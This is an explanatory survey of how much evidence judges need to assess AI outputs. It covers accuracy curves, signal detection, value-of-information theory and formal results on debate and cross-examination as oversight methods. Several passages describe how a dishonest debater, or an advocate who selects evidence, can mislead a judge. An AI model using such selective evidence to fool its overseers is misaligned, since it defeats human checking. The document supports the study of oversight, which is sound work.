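# How much evidence human evaluators need to judge AI outputs: smooth gains, plateaus, thresholds and overload

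## What it means for accuracy to depend on the amount of evidence

People check the outputs of AI systems to train the systems, to test them before release, or to decide whether to act on a particular answer. In each case, somebody has to choose how much evidence the checker will see. More evidence takes more time and money, so it matters how much the extra evidence improves accuracy.

Suppose an AI system has read a long story and answered a question about it, and a person who hasn't read the story must judge whether the answer is right. We could show that person one quotation from the story, ten quotations, or the whole text. With one quotation, the person may do little better than guessing. The whole text would settle most questions but might take half an hour to read. Ten quotations fall somewhere between, but we can't tell from this description alone whether they would make the person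 nearly as accurate as the whole text would, or barely more accurate than one quotation would.

The *judge* is the person who decides, or in some experiments an AI model standing in for that person. The case simplifies a set-up from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which experts knew the source and judges saw only the short passages the experts chose to reveal. The paper compared two procedures. In *debate*, two experts argue for opposing answers. In *consultancy*, a single expert argues for one answer, which may be wrong, with no opponent to reply. In each *round*, every expert takes one turn to argue, and then the judge may respond or decide.

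### Measuring the amount

The *amount of evidence* is how much material a judge receives for one judgment. Researchers count it in words, rounds, documents, cues or minutes. A cue is a piece of information that bears on the answer, such as an inconsistent date. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes people who oversee AI systems as searching for cues that point to a problem.

Different measures of the amount of evidence can give different results. Ten quotations that all make the same point contain many words but only one cue. A document can be a paragraph or three hundred pages. With two minutes to read, a judge who gets the whole story has more words than a judge who gets ten quotations, but may well read fewer of the words that matter. Rounds also vary in size. In the sessions Michael and colleagues ran with human participants, a round of debate contained more text on average than a round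 of consultancy, but less quotation from the story.

A finding that accuracy stops rising after three rounds can't be converted into a number of words unless we know how long the rounds were. Different measures of the amount of evidence also tend to increase together. Extra documents take extra time to read, so if judges do better with them, either the documents or the added time could be the reason. To find out which, an experimenter has to hold one of them fixed.

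### Four shapes of accuracy curve

An *accuracy curve* plots the share of correct judgments against the amount of evidence. The invented figures below give the percentage of correct judgments when judges receive two, four, six, eight or ten quotations.

| Shape (invented figures) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain with diminishing returns | 60 | 68 | 74 | 78 | 80 |
| Plateau | 60 | 72 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
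| Threshold effect | 60 | 60 | 61 | 76 | 80 |
| Rise and fall | 60 | 78 | 88 | 85 | 80 |

Under steady gain with diminishing returns, each added pair of quotations improves accuracy by less than the previous pair, first by 8 points, then by 6, 4 and 2. One would expect this pattern when each quotation provides a small, separate hint. When mistakes have serious consequences, the last pair may still be worth adding for its 2 points.

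A *plateau* is the part of a curve where more evidence no longer raises accuracy. It can be well below 100%. In the invented series it is at 80%, perhaps because some questions are too ambiguous for any quotation to resolve.

With a *threshold effect*, accuracy improves little or not at all until the amount of evidence passes some minimum, and then improves clearly. This could happen if the answer depends on a character's motive, which the judge can recognize only with passages from several scenes. Someone who tested only two and four quotations, when the minimum was higher, would wrongly conclude that quotations do not help.

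In the last row, accuracy peaks at six quotations and then declines. The obvious explanation is *overload*, a fall in accuracy caused by adding more evidence than the judge can process. But the later quotations might instead be misleading, so that even a judge who reads them all carefully can go wrong. Giving judges more time with the same ten quotations would help distinguish the two explanations, since extra time should reduce overload but help much less with misleading quotations.

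All of these curves are averages over many judges, and an average can have a shape that no individual judge's curve has. The same problem occurs in studies of how patients respond to different doses of a drug. FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), a guideline for drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States, warns that an individual patient's curve usually differs from the group's. If five judges each jump from guessing to certainty, one at two quotations, one at four, and so on up to ten, their average climbs in a straight line even though each judge has a threshold.

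### The judge's own threshold

Psychologists also use "threshold" in a different sense. In many of their models of decision-making, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a certain level of support, called the *acceptance threshold*, and then decides. Hausmann and Läge (2008), in *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making*, describe this threshold as a person's "desired level of confidence". A higher threshold favours accuracy over speed. According to *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, some models keep it fixed during a decision and others let it drop as time passes. It also varies between people, and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators of AI answers differed in their "personal thresholds for what counts as good enough".

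An acceptance threshold is the amount of evidence a judge wants before deciding. A threshold effect is a sharp change in accuracy once the evidence reaches a certain amount, and neither implies the other. For example, a cautious judge may want eight quotations before deciding and a hasty one two, while accuracy rises smoothly with every quotation for both.

Judges who stop when they feel sure enough read more evidence on difficult questions. Suppose they stop after two quotations on easy questions and are right 95% of the time. On hard questions they would be right 55% of the time after two quotations, so they continue to ten and reach 70%. A plot of accuracy against quotations read would show a drop from 95% to 70%, even though the extra quotations raised accuracy on the hard questions by 15 percentage points. Michael and colleagues let judges end each session when they wished, with a small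 score penalty for each added round, so a comparison of their short and long sessions would have this problem. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* explains the usual remedy, which is for the experimenter to set the stopping point.

### Right outputs and wrong outputs

Judges with the same overall accuracy can also differ in how many wrong outputs they catch. Suppose that 80 of 100 AI outputs are right. A judge who accepts everything scores 80% but catches none of the wrong outputs. A judge who accepts 70 of the 80 right outputs and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones also scores 80%, but catches half of the wrong outputs. Studies therefore need to report accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs or, equivalently, the rates of *false acceptance* (accepting a wrong output) and *false rejection* (rejecting a right one).

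*Over-reliance* is accepting an AI's answer or advice when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behavior, distinct from feelings of trust. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. It applies the term only when, on cases the AI assistant gets wrong, judges who see the assistant's material do worse than judges who work without it. The comparison matters because people can also get hard questions wrong without AI help.

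Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, makes the split precise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for faulty AI outputs. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that a judge rejects and F the share of right outputs that the judge rejects. The theory then defines two quantities, where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

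d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes d′ as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the judge, and c as where the judge draws the line between them. A negative c means the judge is inclined to reject work.

Two more invented judges differ only in how readily they reject outputs. The trusting judge rejects 70% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, while the suspicious judge rejects 90% of wrong outputs and 30% of right ones. Both have a d′ of about 1.8, so they are equally good at telling right from wrong, but c is 0.38 for the trusting judge and −0.38 for the suspicious one. If half of the outputs are wrong, both judges score 80%. If only a fifth are wrong, the trusting judge scores 86% and the suspicious judge 74%. In that second case, if longer evidence did nothing except turn trusting judges into suspicious ones, accuracy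 would fall by 12 points. This would look like overload, even though the judges could still discriminate as well as before.

Conversely, overall accuracy can rise misleadingly when people stop checking. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI's output unchecked when a task demands more than they can process. If a suspicious judge began accepting everything for this reason, their accuracy would rise from 74% to 80%.

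Whether suspicion or trust is better depends on how accurate the AI is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a model of advice-taking to show that leaning towards acceptance raises overall accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. For a drug dose, though, a hospital might prefer the suspicious judge at 74% to the trusting one at 86% if accepting a wrong dose would do more harm than rejecting a correct one.

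Judges can also state their *confidence*, usually as a probability that their answer is right. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a judge is and how often the judge is right. A judge who reports 90% confidence on fifty answers and gets thirty-five of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The common summary, expected calibration error, groups judgments into bands by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more judgments. Calibration needs its own curve because extra evidence could make judges more confident without making them more accurate. Accuracy would then plateau while calibration got worse.

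### What a study needs to tell the shapes apart

A study that compared two quotations with ten would find 60% and 80% in every row of the table above. McClelland (1999) writes in *Representative and Efficient Designs* that, in research on judgment, extreme values are very good for showing that a relation rises but "useless for distinguishing between the alternative function forms". Testing six quotations as well would distinguish the four invented curves, which are at 74%, 80%, 61% and 88% at that point.

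The drug guideline reaches the same conclusion. One dose against a placebo can show that a drug works but "cannot define the dose-response relationship", so the FDA recommends three or more randomly assigned levels, one of which may be zero. *So you want to run an experiment, now what?* (List, Sadoff and Wagner, 2010) gives the minimum as one more level than the order of the polynomial that describes the curve. A curve with a single bend therefore needs three amounts, and one that starts flat, climbs and flattens again needs at least four. Three amounts are a bare minimum because accuracies of 60%, 80% and 80% at two, six and ten quotations would fit either a plateau or a peak at eight.

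The amounts tested also have to include the range where accuracy changes. Drug trials often turn out to have tested only doses on the plateau, where a higher dose adds little or no effect. Researchers who tested only six, eight and ten quotations could make the same mistake and conclude that the amount of evidence doesn't affect accuracy.

Randomly assigning the amount of evidence deals with the problem that arises when judges choose their own amount, or when organisations send reviewers the thickest files for the most difficult cases. A similar problem occurs in drug trials where doctors raise the dose until the patient responds. The poor responders end up on the highest dose, and a crude analysis then shows a misleading inverted U. A subtler problem arises when every judge gets the amounts in rising order, for instance by stating an opinion after each round of the same debate. Time on the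 task then rises with the amount of evidence, so the design cannot separate their effects.

Then there is the number of judgments. For a comparison of two proportions, p₀ and p₁ with average p̄, List and colleagues give a formula for the number needed at each amount. With the usual settings it is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is the chance of finding a difference between two amounts of evidence that actually produce equal accuracy. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a rise from 75% to 80%, the bracket comes to 1.96 × 0.5906 + 0.84 × 0.5895, or about 1.653. Its square is 2.73, and dividing by 0.05² gives roughly 1,093. So a study needs about 1,100 independent judgments per amount of evidence, or 3,300 in total for three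 amounts and 5,500 for five.

The number of judgments needed depends heavily on the size of the rise. About 250 judgments per amount are enough to detect a rise from 75% to 85%. List and colleagues note that experimenters in economics commonly put about thirty people in each group. With thirty judgments per amount, a study could reliably detect a rise from 75% only if it reached about 99%. The last step of the steady-gain row, from 78% to 80%, takes about 6,500 judgments per amount. Only that step distinguishes steady gain from a plateau at the top of the curve, so a small study that finds no difference between its two largest amounts has not shown that there is a plateau. To argue for a plateau, researchers should say in advance how small a gain they would count as negligible, and then show that the true gain is smaller than that.

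These figures assume that judgments are independent, but judgments by the same person rarely are. If each judge sees only one amount of evidence and makes m judgments, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same judge. With twenty judgments each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the requirement for each amount rises from 1,093 judgments to about 2,130, which takes 107 judges. Having each judge work with every amount can reduce this number, but habits formed on cases with ten quotations may carry over to cases with two.

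A study needs still more judgments if it measures accuracy separately on right and wrong outputs. To detect a rise from 75% to 80% in the share of errors that judges catch, it needs about 1,100 independent judgments of wrong outputs at each amount of evidence. That means about 2,200 judgments per amount if half of the outputs are wrong, and about 5,500 if one in five is wrong.

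## What statistics and decision theory predict about extra evidence

Depending on the situation, a judge who weighs every cue correctly can show steady gains, a plateau or a threshold effect as evidence increases, but not overload. If the judge's only aim is to be right as often as possible, more evidence can't lower accuracy on average, because the judge can always ignore it, as Moscarini and Smith point out in *The Law of Large Demand for Information* (2002).

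### Independent cues

Suppose half of an AI system's answers are right, and each cue gives the judge a number. The number averages +½ for right answers and −½ for wrong ones, and it varies around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. The averages lie one standard deviation apart, so a single cue has a sensitivity of d′ = 1. The judge does best by averaging the cues and accepting the answer if the result is above zero. When the errors in the cues are independent, averaging n of them divides the standard deviation by √n. Sensitivity therefore grows to √n, and

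accuracy = Φ(√n / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. One cue gives 69% accuracy, five give 87% and twenty give 99%. Going from one cue to five adds about 18 points, while the next fifteen cues together add only 12.

Moscarini and Smith prove that once a judge has many independent cues of the same kind, the gap between the judge's expected payoff and the payoff from knowing the truth shrinks almost exponentially as more are added. For cues with d′ = 1, each further cue eventually removes about 12% of the remaining errors. Better cues shrink the gap faster, so when a judge already has many cues, another one adds less if the cues are good than if they are poor.

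### Cues that share errors

Ten quotations from one unreliable narrator may all mislead in the same direction. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two cues. Averaging cancels the part of the error that is peculiar to each cue but leaves the part that they share. As a result, n correlated cues are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

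Putting this number in place of n in the accuracy formula gives the following percentages of correct judgments.

| Correlation between errors | 1 cue | 5 cues | 20 cues | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 87 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 83 | 91 | 94 |
| 0.3 | 69 | 77 | 81 | 82 |

With ρ = 0.3, the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so accuracy cannot pass about 82%. Accuracy keeps rising toward that limit as cues are added, but going from five cues to twenty adds only about 3 percentage points. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the same problem for estimates with correlated errors and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

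The loss can be severe when a panel of AI models votes on an answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined every possible panel drawn from nine models. All nine together were worth only about two independent votes, and the sixth to ninth models added a combined 0.22 of a vote. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more strongly correlated within a family of models (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for an existing model. Similarly, if a judge already has ten quotations from one narrator, a quotation from someone else would help more than another from that narrator.

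### When extra evidence can't change the verdict

So far, the judge has started with no idea whether the answer is right. Now suppose the AI system is right 80% of the time and the judge knows this. Each piece of evidence independently points to "right" or "wrong" and is correct 70% of the time. With no evidence, the judge should accept every answer and will be correct 80% of the time.

The odds that an answer is right start at 4 to 1. One contrary signal multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, which leaves 12 to 7, a probability of 0.63, so the judge still accepts the answer. One supporting signal only strengthens the case for accepting. A single signal therefore never changes the verdict and has no value for the decision. Two contrary signals lower the odds to 36 to 49, a probability of 0.42, and the judge rejects the answer.

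| Number of signals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 84.7 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
| Wrong answers rejected (%) | 0 | 0 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 65.2 | 52.8 |
| Right answers rejected (%) | 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 3.1 |

The share of wrong answers that the judge catches goes up and down even though overall accuracy never falls. After two contrary signals, a supporting third one raises the judge's belief that the answer is right back to 0.63, so the judge accepts it. The judge therefore misses more wrong answers but rejects fewer right ones, and since right answers are four times as common, accuracy improves. A researcher who measured only the share of wrong answers caught at two and three signals could mistake the drop for overload.

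The flat part of the curve is longer for better AI systems. If the system is right 95% of the time, the judge needs four more contrary signals than supporting ones before rejecting an answer. The first three signals therefore don't improve accuracy, and the fourth raises it only from 95.0% to 95.4%. An experiment would need about 3,500 independent judgments at each amount of evidence to detect even the larger rise in the table, from 80.0% to 82.6%, according to the sample-size formula from List and colleagues.

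Two signals can therefore be useful together even when neither is useful alone. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) defines the marginal value of a second signal as the value of both signals minus the value of the first alone. In the example, the second signal is worth 2.6 points to someone who also sees the first, but nothing on its own.

Voting produces a similar flat step. If two reviewers have equal votes and toss a coin when they disagree, they are right as often as one reviewer. With reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, accuracy is 70% for one or two reviewers and 78% for three. *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making* tested every group that could be formed from ten observers. Pairs did no better than single observers under majority rule, but did better under methods that also used features such as response times.

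Those extra features help because they can break ties, and cues of varying strength soften a threshold effect for the same reason. If the judge with the 80% starting belief receives the numerical cues from the earlier example, a single cue is occasionally strong enough to change the verdict. The first cue then adds 1.4 points, the second 2.8, the third 2.5 and the fourth 2.1. In *The Demand for Information*, Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005) show more generally that when evidence about two possible truths arrives in a continuous stream, the marginal value of information starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls.

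### The Radner–Stiglitz result

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that a small amount of information can have zero marginal value. Let V(θ) be the payoff that a judge expects from the best decision available with an amount θ of information, where θ = 0 means none. Under their conditions,

V′(0) = 0

If the information is ever worth anything, its marginal value must therefore increase over some range before it can decline.

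*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions. There are finitely many possible truths and signals. The probability of each signal changes smoothly as θ rises from zero. The best decision also changes continuously, and at θ = 0 it is the same whatever the signal.

When the signals carry almost no information, the judge makes almost the same decision after each one, so changing how often each signal appears has almost no effect on the payoff. Adjusting the decision slightly also gains nothing to a first approximation, because the decision was already the best one for the starting belief and the payoff is nearly flat around that maximum.

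For example, suppose our judge, who believes that an answer has an 80% chance of being right, receives one signal whose reliability can range from 50% (chance) to 100%. Until its reliability passes 80%, the judge should accept every answer regardless of the signal, and accuracy stays at 80%. Above that point the judge should follow the signal, so a 90% reliable signal gives 90% accuracy. A judge whose starting belief is 50% should follow any signal that is better than chance, so accuracy rises with reliability from the start.

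Chade and Schlee show by example that the result can fail when its conditions are not met. This can happen when a small amount of information consists of rare but conclusive evidence. Suppose a check conclusively exposes 5% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. The check immediately raises our judge's accuracy from 80% to 81%. A direct contradiction in a source could work like this, but a vague hint of unreliability could not.

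De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found that the first small amount of information has zero marginal value, whatever the judge's preferences, if the average change in belief shrinks faster than the amount of information as that amount approaches zero. Otherwise, the marginal value is positive for some set of payoffs.

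The value of extra evidence also depends on the judge's current belief. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) defines a "confidence set" as the range of beliefs over which the judge's current decision remains the best one. Information has value only if it might move the judge's belief out of this set. For our judge, the set runs from 0.5 to 1. A judge at 0.5 is undecided, so even weak evidence can be valuable.

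The belief at which a judge should switch from rejecting an answer to accepting it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong answer is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, a judge who is 80% sure that an answer is right should be indifferent between accepting and rejecting it. Following one signal that is correct 70% of the time cuts the expected loss from 0.80 to 0.48, where one false rejection counts as 1. But if the judge had been accepting every answer, accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. More evidence can therefore make an ideal judge less accurate when the aim is to minimize expected loss.

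De Lara and Gossner also consider "flexible" decision-makers, who can adjust their decisions in small steps. A judge who states a probability can do this. In the example with 70% reliable signals, the first signal never changes the verdict but moves the judge's belief to 0.90 or 0.63. The average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (counting right as 1 and wrong as 0) falls from 0.160 to 0.143. An experiment could detect this benefit if it recorded probabilities, but not if it recorded only verdicts.

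The remaining dispute is about how to measure the amount of information. Chade and Schlee show that relabelling the units, such as converting minutes into hours, can't solve the problem that Radner and Stiglitz raised. If the first unit has zero marginal value and a positive cost, buying a little is still worse than buying none. But the way evidence accumulates does matter. In one common model, the gap between the average signals for different truths grows in proportion to the amount of information, θ. In another, it grows with √θ, as it does when θ counts independent observations. In the √θ model, the first small amount of information separates the truths much faster and may have positive marginal value.

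*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) measures the amount of evidence by how far it is expected to move the judge's belief from its starting point. By this measure, many different bodies of evidence count as the same amount. If the judge gets the most useful evidence of each amount, marginal value is positive from the start and never increases. If the judge gets the least useful, the first small amounts are worthless for almost every starting belief. Neither case describes a stack of documents that nobody has sorted by usefulness, so the result doesn't rule out a threshold effect when we measure evidence in pages or minutes, though it does suggest that careful selection could remove one.

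### Judges who choose when to stop

In *sequential sampling models*, a judge gathers evidence until it reaches an acceptance threshold. The best-known version, the drift diffusion model, depends on three quantities: the drift rate, which is how fast the evidence favours one side on average; the boundaries, which are the acceptance thresholds for the two verdicts; and the starting point, which reflects the judge's initial belief. *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* describes decades of experiments with humans and other animals that support such theories.

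Suppose a judge starts out considering two verdicts equally likely, receives signals that are correct 70% of the time, and stops as soon as one verdict is ahead by two signals. The odds in favour of that verdict are then (0.7/0.3)², or 49 to 9, so the judge is right 84.5% of the time. This is true whether the judge stops after two signals or ten, so a plot of accuracy against the number of signals read would be flat. If an experimenter fixed the number of signals instead, accuracy would rise from 70% after two signals to 90% after ten. The flat line results from the judge's stopping rule and doesn't show that extra signals have stopped improving accuracy.

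Letting judges decide when to stop saves effort. This judge reads 3.4 signals on average, and a judge who always read five would be slightly less accurate, at 83.7%. When the evidence is weaker, a judge can keep nearly the same accuracy by reading more signals. With signals that are correct only 60% of the time, a judge who waited for a lead of four would reach 83.5% accuracy after an average of 13.4 signals.

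A judge's initial belief affects which mistakes they make. Suppose the judge starts with a 0.8 probability that an answer is correct, accepts it once that probability reaches 0.9 and rejects it once it falls to 0.1. If each signal is 70% reliable, the judge will accept after seeing one more supporting signal than contrary signals, but will reject only after seeing five more contrary signals than supporting ones. The judge would be right about 91% of the time but would accept 42% of the wrong answers.

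*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes, without data, that fluent AI outputs push people's starting points dangerously close to acceptance. *A race to belief* (2025) fitted a model of this kind to people's choices between AI and human informants in 30 situations. People favoured AI for questions of knowledge and humans in social situations, but the average starting point was 0.52 in both, close to 0.5, which is neutral on the usual scale. The preference appeared in the drift rate instead. This is only weak evidence against the proposal, because choosing whom to consult is a different task from checking an answer. The experiment also compared situations rather than amounts of evidence.

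### What these models leave out

The accuracy figures so far ignore the effort of reading. *The Cost of Information* (2018) argues that producing information often has a constant marginal cost, so that ten coin flips cost ten times as much as one. Suppose we subtract 1.6 percentage points of accuracy for each signal in the table, and the judge must choose the number of signals in advance. Five signals are then the best choice, with a net score of 80.1, compared with 80.0 for none. If the deduction rises to 1.7 points, the best choice is to read nothing. Keppo and colleagues find the same sudden drop to zero in their general model. Making checking slightly more laborious could therefore lead even sensible reviewers to stop checking altogether.

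The models also assume that the judge processes everything correctly. A natural mistake is to treat correlated cues as independent. With ρ = 0.3 and five cues, this inflates the weight of the evidence (the logarithm of the odds) by a factor of 2.2, so cues that justify 73% confidence produce 90%. With twenty cues, the factor is 6.7 and confidence reaches 99.9%. A judge who starts with a belief of 0.5 still reaches the same verdicts but is too confident in them. If the judge knows that the AI system is right 90% of the time, accuracy also falls, from 90% with no cues to 88% with five and 84% with twenty, because the exaggerated evidence increasingly leads the judge to reject right answers. Weighing the same twenty cues correctly would have raised accuracy to 92%. Slips made while checking further limit how many checks a person can usefully carry out.

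Finally, someone may choose the evidence to persuade the judge, as the experts did in the experiments by Michael and colleagues. For example, an advocate might have ten signals, each correct 70% of the time, and show the judge two that support the answer. A judge who assumed these two were picked at random would become more confident that the answer is right, going from 0.8 to 0.96. But the advocate could find two supporting signals for 85% of wrong answers and nearly all right ones, so the judge's confidence should rise only to 0.82.

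Asking for more supporting signals would help in this case. The advocate could produce five for 95% of right answers but only 15% of wrong ones, so seeing five would justify a belief of 0.96 that the answer is right. But the judge has to know how many signals the advocate could choose from. With forty available, an advocate could find five supporting signals for more than 99% of wrong answers.

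## What proofs about debate and checking say about how much a judge must read

An advocate who selects the evidence can mislead a judge. In a debate, an opponent can answer, and computer scientists have proved several results about how much the judge then needs to read. Most are worst-case results, which give an amount of reading that is enough for a judge to decide every question of a certain kind correctly, as long as the honest debater plays perfectly.

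### Why extra rounds reach harder questions

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through debate. The systems argue in short statements, each trying only to win, and a judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

In one example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge can compare two destinations but can't search through all of them, and prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look better. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which favours Bali again. Each reply reverses the verdict, so a judge who stops once they feel sure may stop at the wrong moment. Irving and colleagues therefore end the debate when one side has nothing left to say that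 would change the judge's mind, regardless of how sure the judge needs to be to accept an answer.

The formal version of the idea replaces the person with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, q. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Statements | Formula | What the judge can settle | Class |
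|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | Questions the judge can answer alone | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | Whether a solution exists, once Alice supplies it | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Whether some proposal survives every objection | Σ₂P |
| n | ∃x ∀y ∃z … | Proposals, objections, replies and so on, n deep | ΣₙP |
| Polynomially many | ∃x ∀y ∃z … | Anything solvable with a polynomial amount of memory | PSPACE |

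With one statement, Alice can show the judge a completed sudoku grid, which is hard to find but easy to check. With two, Bob can answer her proposal with the best objection available. If the proposal survives that objection, it would have survived the others too, so the judge doesn't need to hear them. Each further statement adds another layer of replies and moves the judge up one level, so a full round of two statements moves the judge up two. The judge still follows a single line of argument, even though the full tree of possible arguments may be far too large to read.

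Adding a statement never shrinks the class of questions. Complexity theorists have long believed that it always enlarges the class, but Irving and colleagues do not try to prove this. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge reaches PSPACE, which includes problems that would take a computer exponentially long to solve directly.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat this until, after 100 rounds, a single number is left. The judge tests whether that number is prime and otherwise only has to add and subtract.

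If this debate stopped after 50 rounds, the two sides would still disagree about a range of roughly a thousand trillion numbers. A judge who can test only a few numbers would have learned almost nothing about who is right. The debate therefore has a threshold, because the judge can't settle the question until the disputed range is small enough to check.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the pixels the debaters revealed. Debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. The two extra pixels raised accuracy by 11 percentage points without debate but by less than 4 with it, as one would expect if the debaters picked the most informative pixels. The researchers fixed the number of pixels and reported only these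 two amounts, too few to show the shape of the accuracy curve.

### Reading 23 bits of a million-entry transcript

A judge doesn't have to read everything the debaters write. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a question correctly. The bits can come from the question's input or the debate transcript, and the judge can choose each one based on those already read.

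The main tool is *cross-examination*. Suppose the question is whether a million-bit file contains an odd number of ones. A circuit of about a million simple gates can work this out, with each gate combining the running answer with the next bit.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, which makes about a million entries.
2. Bob points to one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. He needs 20 bits to name it, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.
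3. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits, Alice's entry for that gate and the gate's two inputs, which makes 23 bits in total.
4. If the entry doesn't follow from the inputs, Bob wins. If it does, Alice wins.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, so an honest Bob can always find something to point to. If every gate is right, a dishonest Bob has nothing to point to. (If Alice's last entry contradicts the answer she is defending, Bob can point to that instead.) In general, with logarithms to base 2,

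bits read ≤ log(number of gates) + 3

Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit, and a circuit with a billion gates takes 33.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to every question that a polynomial-time judge can settle by debate. Alice writes out the judge's computation as well, and Bob looks for an error in it. The judge then needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length.

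They also prove that if the right answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least log n bits, which is 20 for the million-bit file. Each bit the judge reads is either 0 or 1, so it can send the judge to one of two places next. A judge who reads 19 bits can therefore consult at most 2¹⁹ − 1, or about 524,000, different places across all possible debates. That leaves some bits of the file that the judge never reads in any debate, and changing any one of them would change the right answer without changing the verdict. A judge who chooses at random where to look, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, still needs at least log n − 3 bits, or 17.

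The same argument limits how accurate a judge who reads ℓ bits can be. This limit applies to a set of deliberately difficult cases, which are pairs of files that differ in one bit and have identical transcripts.

accuracy ≤ ½ + (2^ℓ − 1) / 2n

| Bits read | 10 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible accuracy (%) | 50.1 | 51.6 | 56.6 | 63.1 | 76.2 | 100 |

Reading fifteen bits barely helps the judge here, but reading five more can take the judge from guessing to certainty. The first bits add almost nothing, as in the Radner–Stiglitz result, but for a different reason. Most of the bits the judge reads only specify where to look, and an incomplete address is of little use.

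These figures don't translate directly into human reading time. Twenty-three bits is less than three typed letters, but the judge also has to know how the circuit works. A person may need several pages of context to check one step of a legal or scientific argument. The proofs also assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open questions whether the logarithmic bound still holds when debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models follow it.

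### A minimum and a maximum number of checks

In these proofs, the judge never makes a mistake while checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for mistakes by both the person and the AI system, in a set-up closer to consultancy than to debate.

Their main example is a conference schedule that an AI system claims is free of conflicts. Before the dialogue starts, the organiser turns this claim into a list of J requirements, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the records. Suppose Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser picks that requirement and compares the times correctly, they find the conflict whatever the AI replies. The organiser rejects the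 schedule after one failed check and accepts it after enough passes.

Three quantities determine how many passes are enough:

- q is the highest chance that a wrong claim passes a correctly executed check. For a random requirement it is 1 − 1/J, since at least one of the J requirements must fail.
- c is the lowest chance that the person executes a check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest AI supplies what the check needs.

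A wrong claim fails a check with a probability of at least c(1 − q), because the person must execute the check correctly and the check must expose the error. Let c₁ be the value of c for the first check, c₂ for the second and so on, and likewise for a. For a review of n checks, multiplying over the checks gives

Rₙ = [1 − c₁(1 − q)] × … × [1 − cₙ(1 − q)]

Cₙ = a₁c₁ × … × aₙcₙ

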